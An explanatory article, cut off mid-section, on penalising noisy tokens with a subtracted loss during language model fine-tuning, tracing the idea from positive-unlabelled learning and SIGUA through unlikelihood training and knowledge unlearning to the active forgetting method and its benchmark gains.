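# Unlearning noisy tokens with a negative loss during fine-tuning, and how the penalty can make training diverge

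## What does it mean to train a language model against a token?

Training a language model against a token means making the model less likely to produce that token at the point where it appears in the training text. Ordinary training makes every token in the text more likely. Training against tokens matters mostly in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a general model to a task. The responses they train on contain errors, filler and sometimes harmful material, often in the same sentence as something worth learning. Developers can leave the bad tokens out of the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, or they can reverse the sign of the loss on those tokens so that training makes them less likely. Reversing the sign can improve the model, but it can also ruin it, because the loss on a token has no upper limit and training can keep increasing it.

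### From scores to a loss

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities must add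 up to 1, one can't change without changing at least one other. Raising the logit of "the", for example, lowers the probability of "all" even if the logit of "all" stays the same.

The token loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token in the text. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token and log is the natural logarithm. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The lowest possible loss is 0, which occurs when the model gives the right token a probability of 1. Training lowers the average loss over many tokens by changing the network's parameters in small steps, a procedure called gradient descent.

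Developers first train a model this way on enormous amounts of general text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on prompts paired with written responses. The loss is the same, but developers normally leave the prompt out of it, as *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *RLHF Book*, explains. The model reads the prompt without learning to predict it. Giving some tokens a weight of zero is therefore common, but standard SFT weights every token in the response equally.

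Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) counts every response token equally, although few responses are flawless. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that one demonstration can mix essential reasoning with interchangeable wording, formatting habits and the occasional factual error. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) find the problem even in good samples, where common phrases outweigh the few words that matter for the task. They treat this as a noisy-label problem, because SFT in effect labels every response token "worth learning" and some of those labels are wrong. According to the RLHF Book, however, models can recover from some noise in the SFT data if further stages of training follow.

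### One response, three treatments

Suppose a training set pairs the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the response "Great question! The capital of Australia is Sydney." The response is wrong because the capital is Canberra. If we count each word and punctuation mark as one token, the response has ten tokens. Suppose the model currently gives them the invented probabilities below.

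| Token | Mark | Probability p | Token loss −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | negative (boilerplate) | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| question | negative (boilerplate) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| ! | negative (boilerplate) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The | positive | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| capital | positive | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| of | positive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Australia | positive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| is | positive | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Sydney | negative (false) | 0.20 | 1.61 |
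| . | positive | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A positive token is one marked for learning, and a negative token is one marked as suspect. A person can mark the tokens here at a glance, but a real data set needs an automatic score, and some of its labels will be wrong.

Standard SFT trains on all ten tokens with a weight of +1 each, and the average loss is 0.62. Li and colleagues explain that the loss pushes on a training token's logit with size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so less likely tokens get a stronger push. "Sydney" gets a push of 0.80 and "of" gets 0.05. The four negative tokens together receive 2.05 out of a total of 3.15, about two thirds. That share partly reflects the numbers chosen, but a well-informed model is likely to give low probability to tokens that make a statement false, so standard SFT tends to push harder on them.

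Ignoring the negative tokens means giving them a weight of 0. The average loss over the remaining six tokens is 0.22. The ignored tokens stay in the text, so the model still uses "Sydney" as context when it predicts the full stop. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use this deliberately in continued pretraining. Their method gives toxic passages either no loss or a penalty, and trains normally on the harmless tokens that follow, so that the model learns to interpret toxic language without learning to write it. But ignoring "Sydney" does not directly lower the probability of 0.20 that the model already gives it, so this treatment does not directly remove a mistake that was there before fine-tuning.

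Penalising gives the negative tokens a weight of −λ, where the penalty weight λ (lambda) is a positive number, usually well below 1. This reverses the push, so training lowers the logit of "Sydney" and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60, then "Canberra" gets three quarters of the upward push, and the penalty helps. If the model gives "Canberra" little probability and favours "Melbourne", then "Melbourne" gets most of the push. Whether the penalty helps depends on the probabilities the model already assigns, because the penalty doesn't specify the right answer.

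Li and colleagues show that a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the direct push towards a training token but cannot reverse it. They limit this result to the direct effect of one term in the loss, because all tokens share the same parameters and training on other tokens can still raise or lower the probability of "Sydney".

### Signs on a single scale

Learning, ignoring and penalising fit into one formula, which Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, use to sort the field. Their position paper gives each token a priority Φ (phi), which may depend on the text before it, and defines the loss as

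loss = −Σ Φ(token) × log p(token),

summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the data. Where Φ is above zero the model learns the token, faster if Φ is large. Where Φ is zero the token has no say. Where Φ is below zero the model moves away from it.

Researchers disagree about whether to penalise tokens that are merely uninformative. Shen and colleagues reserve negative priority for tokens that lead away from good text, such as hallucinations, toxic content and broken reasoning. They give zero priority to tokens of no use to the task, because training on them is wasteful but not necessarily harmful. In our example, this would mean penalising "Sydney" and ignoring "Great question!". In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning data, and they put uninformative and misleading tokens in the same negative set. They argue that forgetting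 both kinds frees capacity and reduces overfitting. Penalising "Great question!" is harder to justify, since the phrase is good English and may be welcome in another reply.

Shen and colleagues also describe methods that only keep or drop tokens. These methods treat a harmful token as unselected, with a priority of zero, so they don't correct the model by training against it. According to Shen and colleagues, however, they are much more robust when the scores used to mark tokens are unreliable.

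The theoretical motivation for the formula defines Φ as the ratio of a text's probability in an ideal distribution to its probability in the data. This accounts for weights of zero or more, but a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative, so the minus sign has to be treated as a separate training rule. That rule makes the optimiser lower a token's probability without specifying a target distribution.

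### The combined objective

Taheri and colleagues train on positive and negative tokens in the same run, which is called active forgetting here. Their objective, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

objective = (mean token loss over positive tokens) − λ × (mean token loss over negative tokens).

The second term subtracts the mean loss on the negative tokens, multiplied by λ. In the example, the six positive tokens have a mean loss of 0.216 and the four negative tokens have a mean loss of 1.233, so with λ = 0.1 the objective is 0.216 − 0.123 = 0.093. With λ = 0, the second term vanishes and training ignores the negative tokens.

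Because each group has its own mean, a token's weight depends on how many others share its mark. Here each positive token has a weight of 1/6, or 0.167, and each negative token has a weight of 0.1/4, or 0.025. If we instead follow Shen and colleagues and ignore the boilerplate, "Sydney" is the only negative token and has the whole 0.1, four times as much as before with λ unchanged. The shorthand "+1, 0 and −λ" therefore describes the weights before averaging. Shen and colleagues' overview table is even less precise. It lists the method of Taheri and colleagues with a priority of −1 and externally supplied labels, but Taheri and colleagues raise λ over the run to a maximum of about 0.25 in their main experiments, and they score the tokens by comparing two models.

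The method subtracts the loss on each bad token, which is the token's negative log-likelihood, from the training objective. With weight λ, this adds −λ × (−log p) = λ × log p to the objective. Training minimises the objective, and this term falls as p falls, so the model learns to make the token less likely. The method is also called gradient ascent, because minimising a subtracted loss means increasing the original one. People sometimes describe it as "subtracting likelihood", which is right only if they think of training as maximising log-likelihood, in which case subtracting the log-likelihood of the bad tokens gives the same method. Subtracting the probability of "Sydney" from an objective that is being minimised would teach the model the error, because the objective would fall as "Sydney" became more likely.

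A different penalty uses no subtraction at all. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, defined the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), in order to stop models from repeating themselves. It measures how far the model is from giving the token no chance at all, and one adds it to the ordinary loss with a plus sign. Putting it into the example with the same λ gives 0.216 + 0.1 × 1.047 = 0.321. The two penalties favour the same direction, a lower p, but they behave very differently on the way there:

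| Probability p of the negative token | Subtracted loss, log p | Unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.0001 |

The unlikelihood loss is large when the model is likely to produce the token and approaches zero as the token becomes rare. Once the token's probability p is down to 0.02, lowering it further barely reduces this loss, but the subtracted loss still falls by the same amount with each tenfold cut in p.

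The token-level version of Welleck and colleagues' method also has an advantage over active forgetting, because the training text supplies a good token at every position. The penalty applies to other candidates for that position, such as words that have already appeared in the text, so the model learns what to write as well as what to avoid. In the Australian example, the bad token is the training text, and nothing in the data mentions Canberra.

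### The same loss in machine unlearning

Most of what researchers know about the subtracted loss comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes the basic method as negating the original training loss on the data to be forgotten. A common variant, which *Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses, adds a retain loss, the ordinary loss on the data to keep. This is the combined objective again, with the data to keep as the positive tokens and the data to forget as the negative tokens.

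Unlearning aims to remove something chosen beforehand, and it fails if the model can still produce it. Active forgetting penalises a token such as "Sydney" to improve the model's performance on its task, and is judged by that performance. Taheri and colleagues therefore call the penalty a form of regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting flaws in its data. A small λ can be enough for this, and the token need only become less likely than before. Evidence from unlearning shows what kind of damage this loss can do, but much of that evidence comes from applying the loss more aggressively than fine-tuning requires.

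### A loss without an upper limit

As the unwanted token's probability p approaches zero, −log p rises without limit, so *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) concludes that gradient ascent has no ceiling. Training can always increase the loss further, either by lowering the unwanted token's logit or by raising the logits of others. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds that the subtracted loss on its own has no stationary point, meaning there are no parameter values at which the gradient is zero and training could settle.

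In the example, cutting the probability of "Sydney" from 0.20 to 0.02, with everything else unchanged, lowers the objective from 0.093 to 0.036. Another tenfold cut lowers it to −0.022, which is lower than ordinary training could reach. Predicting all six positive tokens perfectly would lower the objective by 0.216, the most those tokens can lower it. Four tenfold cuts to "Sydney" lower it by 0.230, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by another 0.058.

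## How did earlier methods penalise labels and words they distrusted?

Classification researchers subtracted losses before anyone did so with language models. Some of the labels in their data were missing or wrong, and they encountered negative losses and unstable training early on.

### A loss term subtracted by design

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans that doctors have marked as showing a disease, and many more that nobody has examined, some of which also show it. Training a classifier on such data is called learning from positive and unlabelled data. The simplest approach treats every unlabelled scan as healthy, but this penalises the classifier for recognising the disease in those that do show it.

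The remedy, which du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama introduced in 2014, is to subtract the unfair part of the penalty. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, write π for the share of positives in the population and assume that it is known. The risk, meaning the average loss over the whole population, is then estimated as

π × (loss from calling known positives positive) + (loss from calling unlabelled examples negative) − π × (loss from calling known positives negative).

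Over the whole population, the difference between the last two terms equals the loss on the true negatives, so it cannot be negative, but on a finite training set it can be. A flexible network can memorise the known positives, classify them as positive with great confidence, and classify everything else as negative. The first two terms then shrink towards zero while the last term, which is subtracted, grows. With π = 0.5 and an average loss of 6 in the last term, the estimated risk would be about −3, although no classifier has a true risk below 0. Kiryo and colleagues point out that if the loss has no upper limit, the estimate may diverge to minus infinity.

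They demonstrated the problem by training a small network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. The estimated risk kept falling and went negative. On new digits, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but ended up worse. It overfitted even though the loss always lay between 0 and 1, which kept the estimate from falling below −π.

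Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative risk estimator replaces the difference between the last two terms with zero whenever it is negative. The program checks the difference on each mini-batch, a small random portion of the data. If the difference is negative, the program takes a step to raise it, scaling the step by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. On four data sets with 1,000 labelled positives each, the uncorrected method overfitted and the corrected one did not. On three of them, the corrected method also beat ordinary training with a limited number of true negatives.

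The method still needs a value for π. When Kiryo and colleagues supplied values up to 20% off, setting π too low did more harm than setting it too high. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that minimising these estimators, including the non-negative one, penalises the negative examples too little. Researchers still build on the non-negative estimator, as in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026). The correction also works only on averages, because it uses the share of positives among the unlabelled examples without identifying which ones are positive.

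### Gradient ascent on suspect labels

Penalising individual examples requires a guess about which labels are wrong. *Pumpout* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2018) used such guesses to penalise examples in data where every example has a label but many labels are false. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. By the time a false label stands out, the network may already have memorised it, and leaving the example out from then on may not undo the damage.

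Han and colleagues compare the problem to adding up 100 numbers and then learning that ten should have been left out. Subtracting the ten is quicker than starting again. The comparison is loose, because each training step depends on all the steps before it, so a later step in the opposite direction does not exactly cancel an earlier one.

They published the final version as *SIGUA* (2020), short for stochastic integrated gradient underweighted ascent. For each mini-batch, the algorithm does the following:

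1. Compute the loss on every example.
2. Add the losses of the good examples to a running total.
3. Multiply the losses of the bad examples by γ and subtract them from the total.
4. Leave out examples that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.
5. Divide the total by the number of examples in the mini-batch, compute the gradient and update the network.

Each whole example gets a weight of +1, 0 or −γ. The 2018 version had no fourth step and treated an example as bad whenever it failed the test for good ones.

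The first way of deciding which examples are bad uses the size of the loss. If half the labels are wrong, the half of each mini-batch with the smallest losses counts as good, after a warm-up of ten passes through the data (epochs). The final version marks only the examples with middling losses as bad. It leaves out those with the largest losses, although they are the most suspicious, because Han and colleagues reason that the network has not memorised them well and so has little to forget. Middling losses often belong to false labels that the network has partly memorised, and these losses could soon become small enough for the examples to count as good.

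The second way starts from backward correction, an existing method that uses the probability of each true label turning into each false one. If there are two classes and 20% of the labels in each are flipped, the corrected loss for an example labelled A is 1.33 × (loss for A) − 0.33 × (loss for B). This again contains a subtracted loss and can go negative, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of excessive memorisation. Their rule adds up the corrected losses for all possible labels and marks the example as bad if the sum is negative. As published, the rule could never apply in their main experiments. With both kinds of label noise they tested, as in the two-class example, the corrected losses add up to the same total as the original ones, which is never negative. Since their results differ with and without the rule, the code presumably used another test, such as the sign of a single corrected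 loss.

Han and colleagues warn that full-strength ascent (γ = 1) may completely destroy training, especially with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. They therefore set γ to 0.01 in the loss-size version, and to 0.001 in one case. With backward correction they used γ = 1, which is less dangerous there because the reversed step only raises a loss that has gone negative, and ordinary training resumes once the loss is back above zero. Kiryo and colleagues, whose reversed step works the same way, describe their algorithm as insensitive to γ when the optimiser is adaptive.

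The clearest evidence for ascent comes from a test in which Han and colleagues used the true labels to identify the false ones. They gave false labels to 48,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and let two networks memorise all the labels for 150 epochs. Accuracy on new images was then 23%. Ignoring the false labels for another 150 epochs raised it to 59% in one network and 41% in the other, while ascent with γ = 0.001 raised it to 95% in both. The networks forgot at most 5% of the false labels when these were ignored, and 99% with ascent.

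In the main experiments, the algorithm had to find the mislabelled examples itself. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Symmetric noise replaces a label with one of the other nine at random. Pair noise always replaces it with the next class, so when 45% of labels are replaced, the false label is nearly as common as the true one.

| Label noise | MNIST, loss size | MNIST, backward correction | CIFAR-10, better version |
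|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 98.9% | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| 50% symmetric | 98.1% | 97.7% | 77.1% |
| 45% pair | 89.4% | 99.5% | 81.8% |

The same network trained on correct MNIST labels reached 99.6%. Much of the improvement over standard training may come from selecting examples, with ascent adding less. In another test, Han and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with pictures of house numbers and kept the old labels. Standard training reached 56.4%, training on small-loss examples alone reached 79.7%, and adding ascent raised that to 81.3%. Ascent helped far more in the 95% experiment, where the networks had already memorised the false labels and those labels were marked without error.

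Han and colleagues also supplied the true noise rate, or the full table of flipping probabilities, which a developer would have to estimate. The 2018 paper left theoretical guarantees and naturally noisy data to future work. The 2020 paper calls for more attention to noise that depends on the individual example. Mistakes in written text surely depend on the example, since some sentences are much easier to get wrong than others.

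### Unwanted replies and repeated words

With two classes, pushing a classifier away from a false label also pushes it towards the true one. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so penalising one token doesn't show which of the others is correct. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) nevertheless applied the subtracted loss to text, to stop small dialogue models from producing abusive replies and from answering almost everything with "I don't know".

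For the abusive replies, they wrote a list of 500 sentences such as "i will kill you" and searched for inputs that made the model likely to produce them. They then alternated steps that lowered the probability of the abusive sentence with ordinary training steps on real dialogue, until the sentence no longer counted as likely. In a model trained on technical-support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the listed sentences before this training and 0% after. On a separate list of similar sentences, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity (e raised to the average token loss, so lower is better) rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. It rose more in a model trained on film subtitles, from 70.8 to 77.9.

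The method also reduced stock replies. In a model trained on telephone conversations, the most common reply made up 37.4% of all replies before the penalty and 9.8% after it, close to the 10.0% in the real conversations.

He and Glass penalised whole sentences. Because words such as "you" and "are" occur in many abusive sentences, the model began to give them low probabilities in ordinary text as well. He and Glass solved this by exempting six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty. In the experiment on stock replies, every penalised example contained this marker, so the model learned to avoid it and produced long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the marker's penalty entirely made the replies extremely short, so they kept a tenth of the penalty. These fixes were an early form of token-level marking, done by hand for a few words.

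A few months later, Welleck and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition. They trained a model on over 100 million words of Wikipedia and tested two penalties. The token-level penalty applied at every position to every word already in the text, except the correct next word. The sequence-level penalty applied to words in repeated phrases in 100-word continuations written by the model. It needed only 1,500 updates at the end of training, half of them ordinary ones.

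The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were repeats when the model always chose the most probable next word.

| Training | Repeated sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The token-level penalty raised perplexity by about 5%, while the sequence-level penalty on its own slightly lowered it. This is probably because the token-level rule penalised many words that were good candidates. In human text, the next word has already appeared among the previous 128 words 49% of the time. The sequence-level rule targeted repetitions that the model had produced. Human judges preferred continuations from the model with both penalties to those from ordinary training in 82% of comparisons. With the token-level penalty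 alone, the figure was 57%, which was not a statistically significant preference.

However, both rules depend on repetition being easy for a program to detect, and neither can find a false statement in the training text.

### Removing memorised text

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied the plain subtracted loss to larger models to remove memorised text such as names and addresses. To their knowledge, this was the first work on making a language model unlearn a specific sequence of tokens. He and Glass had already lowered the probability of chosen sentences in the same way, but to correct a model's behaviour rather than delete training data.

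Jang and colleagues used no retain loss, so nothing in the objective protected the rest of the model. They relied instead on stopping training once the model could reproduce the passages no better than text it had never seen. They tested this on GPT-Neo models of three sizes, removing 32 passages of 200 tokens each at once. In the table, "Tokens recalled" is the share of passage tokens that matched the model's first choice, and the dialogue score measures overlap with human replies.

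| Model size (parameters) | Tokens recalled | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

*A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes the damage from this method as minimal or negligible. That fits the largest model, but the smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. The choice of test also matters, because the middle model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed while its dialogue score fell by a quarter.

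The number of passages removed at once also mattered. Removing 128 together substantially damaged models of every size, but removing them in four successive groups of 32 caused almost no loss of benchmark accuracy. In some runs unlearning improved the model. The largest gain for the 2.7-billion-parameter model was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 70.1%. Jang and colleagues had not expected this, and it suggested that forgetting could improve a model as well as protect privacy.

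The damage also depended on what the model had to forget. After ten epochs of unlearning eight passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points of average accuracy when the passages were company emails and 4.5 points when they came from patents. Forgetting structured text, such as email lists and code, seemed to do less harm than forgetting ordinary prose, but Jang and colleagues left the reason to future work.

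## How does active forgetting work in fine-tuning, and what has it gained?

Jang and colleagues had not expected unlearning to improve their models. Taheri and colleagues, who first posted their paper in August 2025, tried to improve theirs deliberately through active forgetting. One of them is Bo Han, whose SIGUA algorithm had already subtracted the losses of mislabelled images. Preference optimisation also combines learning with forgetting, since it raises the probability of answers people prefer and lowers that of answers they reject. But it needs a person or another model to judge the answers, whereas Taheri and colleagues need only the fine-tuning data and a copy of the model to mark the tokens.

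### Marking tokens with a reference model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside part of the fine-tuning data and train a copy of the model on it in the usual way. The copy is the reference model, and the untrained original is the base model.
2. Run both models over the remaining data and record the loss each gives to every response token.
3. Score each token by how far its loss fell: score = base loss − reference loss.
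4. Rank all the tokens by score. The top share, ρ (rho), is positive and the rest are negative.
5. Train the base model on the remaining data with the combined objective.

Since the token loss is −log p, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the reference model's probability to the base model's. The reference model has not seen the responses it scores, so if it predicts a token better than the base model does, the token probably fits a pattern that also occurs in the set-aside data. Taheri and colleagues count such a token as worth learning. If the reference model predicts the token worse, they suspect noise.

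This example reuses the response "Great question! The capital of Australia is Sydney." and its base probabilities. Suppose many replies in the set-aside data open by praising the question, and the reference model gives the invented probabilities below.

| Token | Base probability | Reference probability | Score | Mark when ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 | positive |
| The | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | positive |
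| capital | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 | positive |
| question | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 | positive |
| . | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.06 | positive |
| ! | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | positive |
| is | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | positive |
| of | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | negative |
| Australia | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 | negative |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | negative |

"Sydney" correctly ranks last. But "Great" ranks first because the reference model has learned to praise questions, so the method would train the model to do the same. "Of" and "Australia" are correct, but the base model already predicted them so well that their loss could barely fall. They end up negative because ρ = 0.7 makes three of the ten tokens negative, whatever their scores. In a real run, the ranking covers the whole training set, so the number of negative tokens can range from none in a good response to many in a poor one.

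The score measures whether a token can be learned from similar data, not whether it is true. If the set-aside data repeated the Sydney error often enough, the reference model would learn it and the error would count as positive.

### A penalty that grows during training

Taheri and colleagues increase the penalty weight at every step:

λ = (t_max − t_min) × step / total steps.

In the main experiments t_max is 0.25 and t_min is 0.0001 or less, so λ rises linearly from 0 to just under 0.25. The rise is meant to offset the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and shrinks over the run. With a constant λ, the penalty's effect would fade. Because λ rises while the learning rate falls, the penalty moves the parameters most about halfway through the run.

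The loss averages positive and negative tokens separately, so a token's weight depends on the size of its group as well as on λ. When 70% of the tokens are positive, each has a weight proportional to 1/0.7, or 1.43. At the end of the run, when λ reaches 0.25, each negative token has a weight proportional to 0.25/0.3, or 0.83, which is more than half the weight of a positive token.

### Gains on five benchmarks

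The training data came from five public collections of instructions and responses: Flan v2, WizardLM, Stanford Alpaca, Open Assistant 1 and Dolly. Taheri and colleagues drew random samples of 50,000 and 10,000 examples, the smaller one presumably for the reference model. They fine-tuned three of Meta's LLaMA models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, a technique that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained for one pass through the data and repeated each run three times.

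Taheri and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), LogiQA (logical reasoning), TydiQA (questions in many languages) and ASDiv (arithmetic word problems). The table gives the average of the five scores. Ignoring uses ρ = 0.5 and forgetting uses ρ = 0.7, which they present as the best case for each.

| Treatment | 1B | 3B | 8B |
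|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.63 | 37.40 | 42.67 |
| Standard SFT | 30.37 | 46.90 | 51.02 |
| Ignoring whole responses | 30.88 | 46.36 | 52.16 |
| Forgetting whole responses | 31.62 | 48.27 | 54.71 |
| Ignoring tokens | 32.35 | 48.78 | 55.06 |
| Forgetting tokens | 34.86 | 52.18 | 59.27 |

Forgetting noisy tokens beat standard SFT by 4.49, 5.28 and 8.25 points. Ignoring those tokens accounted for a good part of each gain, and penalising them added the remaining 2.51, 3.40 and 4.21 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two steps contributed about equally.

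Marking individual tokens mattered as much as penalising them. When Taheri and colleagues marked whole responses as good or bad, the penalty still helped, but at every model size, ignoring bad tokens did better on average than penalising bad responses. A penalty on a whole response also pushes the model away from the useful tokens in it. On BoolQ, however, penalising whole responses gave the best results for the two larger models.

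The averages had a standard deviation of at most 0.46 points across repeated runs, so chance differences between runs do not explain the gap. A more serious concern is that Taheri and colleagues chose t_min and t_max based on performance on the benchmark tasks, so the final scores partly reflect settings picked to suit those tests. Forgetting had more opportunities to benefit from this than ignoring, because it has ρ and the two limits on λ to tune, while ignoring has only ρ.

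The gains over ignoring are also uneven:

| Benchmark | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.43 | +3.09 | +6.01 |
| BoolQ | +5.18 | +1.26 | +0.38 |
| LogiQA | +1.26 | +1.97 | +5.62 |
| TydiQA | +2.34 | +8.73 | +9.55 |
| ASDiv | +1.37 | +1.96 | −0.47 |

TydiQA accounts for about half of the gain in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly half in the 8-billion-parameter model. Without it, the smaller model's average gain would be 2.07 points instead of 3.40. Unlike the other four tests, TydiQA is scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. Putting fewer extra words around an answer raises F1 even if the answer itself is no more accurate, so part of this gain may come from briefer answers.

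ASDiv scores also seem to depend on how a model presents its answer. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.93 and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.24, although the larger model is surely no worse at arithmetic. Standard SFT raised the larger model's score to 51.46, a gain that seems to come more from learning to present answers than from learning to calculate.

Some of the smallest model's scores are too low to mean much. LogiQA offers four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 24.34 with ignoring and 25.60 with forgetting. The model's largest gain was on BoolQ, where standard SFT lowered its score from 63.80 to 59.84. With forgetting, it scored 65.39, so most of the gain comes from avoiding the damage done by standard fine-tuning.

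The 8-billion model's TruthfulQA results are better evidence for the penalty. Standard SFT lowered the score slightly, from the untuned model's 45.08 to 44.51. Ignoring the noisy tokens raised it to 52.38, and forgetting them raised it to 58.39. This pattern fits the explanation that fine-tuning teaches the model some falsehoods and the penalty counteracts them, but the benchmark score alone cannot confirm it.

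### Other models and the extra cost

Taheri and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA-2-13B, an older and larger model. In the text, they report that forgetting gained 6.16 points over standard SFT and 4.16 over ignoring, but the scores in their table imply gains of 6.71 and 4.57. Forgetting does better either way, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

They also tested a Qwen model and GPT-Neo, the model family that Jang and colleagues had used. About two thirds of the Qwen gain comes from IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Here too, much of the improvement may be in how the model writes its answers.

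Taheri and colleagues report better performance across various model architectures in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. The abstract no longer includes an earlier claim that forgetting makes responses more diverse. The five main benchmarks could not have shown this, because they all score whether an answer is correct.

The main training runs took about 2, 3 and 5 hours for the three LLaMA sizes on four graphics processors. Forgetting requires extra work beforehand. If the reference model trained on the 10,000-example sample, that added a fifth as many training examples, and both models then had to process the main training set once to produce the scores. Scoring takes less computation than training because it needs no gradients. Ignoring requires the same preparation when it uses the same scores, so forgetting takes extra time only in comparison with standard SFT. The penalty itself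 adds almost no computation, because the model computes the probabilities of the negative tokens anyway.

### Changing the share of negative tokens

The cleanest test of the penalty compares forgetting with ignoring on the same marked tokens, so the two runs differ only in λ. With ρ = 0.7 and the 3-billion-parameter model, Taheri and colleagues got 52.18 with forgetting and 48.39 with ignoring, so the penalty added 3.79 points.

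Forgetting worked best when ρ, the share of tokens marked positive, was 0.7 to 0.8, while ignoring worked best at 0.5 to 0.6. At ρ = 0.4, where the method penalises 60% of all tokens, forgetting did much worse. This is probably because penalising a good token wrongly marked negative teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn, whereas ignoring it only wastes a chance to learn. Forgetting therefore needs a stricter standard for what counts as negative.

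Taheri and colleagues also tried penalising only some of the negative tokens and ignoring the others. This worked less well than penalising all of them, so they concluded that the whole negative set should be forgotten. But if λ stayed the same, penalising only a third of the negative tokens would have tripled the penalty on each one, and the worse results could come from penalising too few tokens or from penalising each one too hard. The larger penalty per token might also explain why, as they report, the method does worse when the negative set is small.

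Taheri and colleagues' result with a threshold of zero is harder to understand. They found that performance suffered when they called a token positive if its loss fell and negative if its loss rose, which removes the need to choose ρ. They describe the lack of a more robust way to identify good tokens as an open problem. Yet they also recommend using the share of tokens with positive "influence" as a first estimate of ρ, which was 0.67 in their experiments. If these are the tokens whose loss fell, a zero threshold gives almost the same division as ρ = 0.7. The two would differ on about 3% of the tokens, which should hardly matter.

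Another reading is possible from the paper's formulas, which define influence as the reference loss minus the base loss, so a positive influence means that the loss rose. A zero threshold would then penalise 67% of the tokens, which could explain the poor result. But 0.67 would be the share of suspect tokens, and there would be no reason to use it as the share of good ones.

### Changing the penalty weight

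Taheri and colleagues compared the rising λ with constant values on the 3-billion-parameter model. The best constant, 0.0001, had an average score of 49.59 according to the text and 49.85 according to a table, compared with 52.18 for the rising λ.

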